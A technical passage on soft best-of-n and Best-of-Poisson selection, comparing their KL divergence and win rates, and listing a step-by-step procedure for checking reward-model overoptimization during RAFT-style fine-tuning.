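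HedgeTune also works for two softer ways of selecting. *Soft best-of-n* samples $n$ responses and returns each with a probability proportional to $e^{\lambda r}$. At $\lambda = 0$ it picks uniformly at random, and as $\lambda$ grows it approaches ordinary best-of-$n$. With raw scores, the probabilities depend on the scale of the scores, as in LIRE's softmax, but replacing the scores with quantiles removes this dependence. With quantiles of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0 and $\lambda = 3$, the probabilities are 64, 24, 9 and 3 percent. The drawback is that D, whose score is clearly bad, is still returned 3 percent of the time.

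*Best-of-Poisson* keeps the top response but varies how many compete. For each prompt it draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean $\mu$, adds 1, samples that many responses and returns the best. Averaging $n u^{n-1}$ over the random $n$ gives

$$(\mu u + 1)\,e^{\mu(u-1)},$$

the factor by which the method multiplies a response's probability. This is very close to the exponential weighting that gives the highest win rate for a given KL divergence. Khalaf and colleagues put the difference at no more than 0.007 nats for the same average quantile. Ordinary best-of-$n$ is nearly optimal too, so the main advantage is that $\mu$ can take any positive value, while $n$ jumps from 1 to 2 to 3.

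With eight samples on average, Best-of-Poisson has a KL divergence of 1.10 nats and a win rate of 87.8 percent, compared with 1.20 nats and 88.9 percent for best-of-8. It protects no better than best-of-$n$ when the reward model ranks bad responses highest. In the worked example, both methods return a worthless response 15 percent of the time with eight samples and more than 70 percent of the time with 64. A small $\mu$ helps for the same reason as a small $n$.

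Soft best-of-$n$ can help more because it limits how often the top response is chosen, however many responses are sampled. Khalaf and colleagues drew 60,000 responses to one prompt and reversed the relationship between proxy and gold reward among the top 5 percent. With about 50 or more samples, soft selection with the best $\lambda$ gave roughly 10 percent more gold reward than ordinary best-of-$n$. With trained proxies, it kept the gold reward at its peak as $n$ grew. When a proxy was useless throughout, the best $\lambda$ was zero.

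The results were closer in Gui, Shao and colleagues' comparison on real responses, where soft selection by rank gained 0.68 points and the cap gained 0.85, a difference within the margin of error. Both studies selected responses at inference. Khalaf and colleagues describe their tuning as a one-time calibration, which is reasonable for a fixed policy, but a policy in training needs a new calibration after each round.

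### A procedure

The steps below assume RAFT-style rounds. The same checks apply to a ranking loss with repeated sampling.

| Step | What to do | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Collect gold judgments on a few hundred of the policy's own prompts, with as many responses to each as the budget allows, and plot gold reward against $n$. | The curve falls from $n = 1$, or the top-ranked responses are worse than average. Fix the reward model before training. |
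| 2 | Choose a small $n$, such as 2 to 8, and a KL budget no larger than the tested range of $n$ supports. | The compounded $n^k$ for the planned rounds exceeds the number of responses tested. |
| 3 | Sample at the highest temperature that still gives sensible text, and rank within each prompt. | Many samples for a prompt are nearly identical, or their scores hardly differ. |
| 4 | Read a random part of the selected responses and compare their length, format and vocabulary with those of the unselected ones. | A feature unrelated to quality, such as emoji or self-praise, is much more common among the winners. |
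| 5 | Fine-tune for one round, save the model and measure its KL divergence on new prompts. | The divergence jumps while the proxy reward on those prompts barely rises. |
| 6 | Score whole, uncut responses from the new model, and have people or an independent judge compare them with the starting model's. | The proxy reward rises but the win rate does not, or responses to the same prompt become more alike. |
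| 7 | Repeat from step 1 with samples from the new model, until the KL budget runs out or the proxy reward slows. | The latest model loses to an earlier one. Return to the model with the best gold result. |
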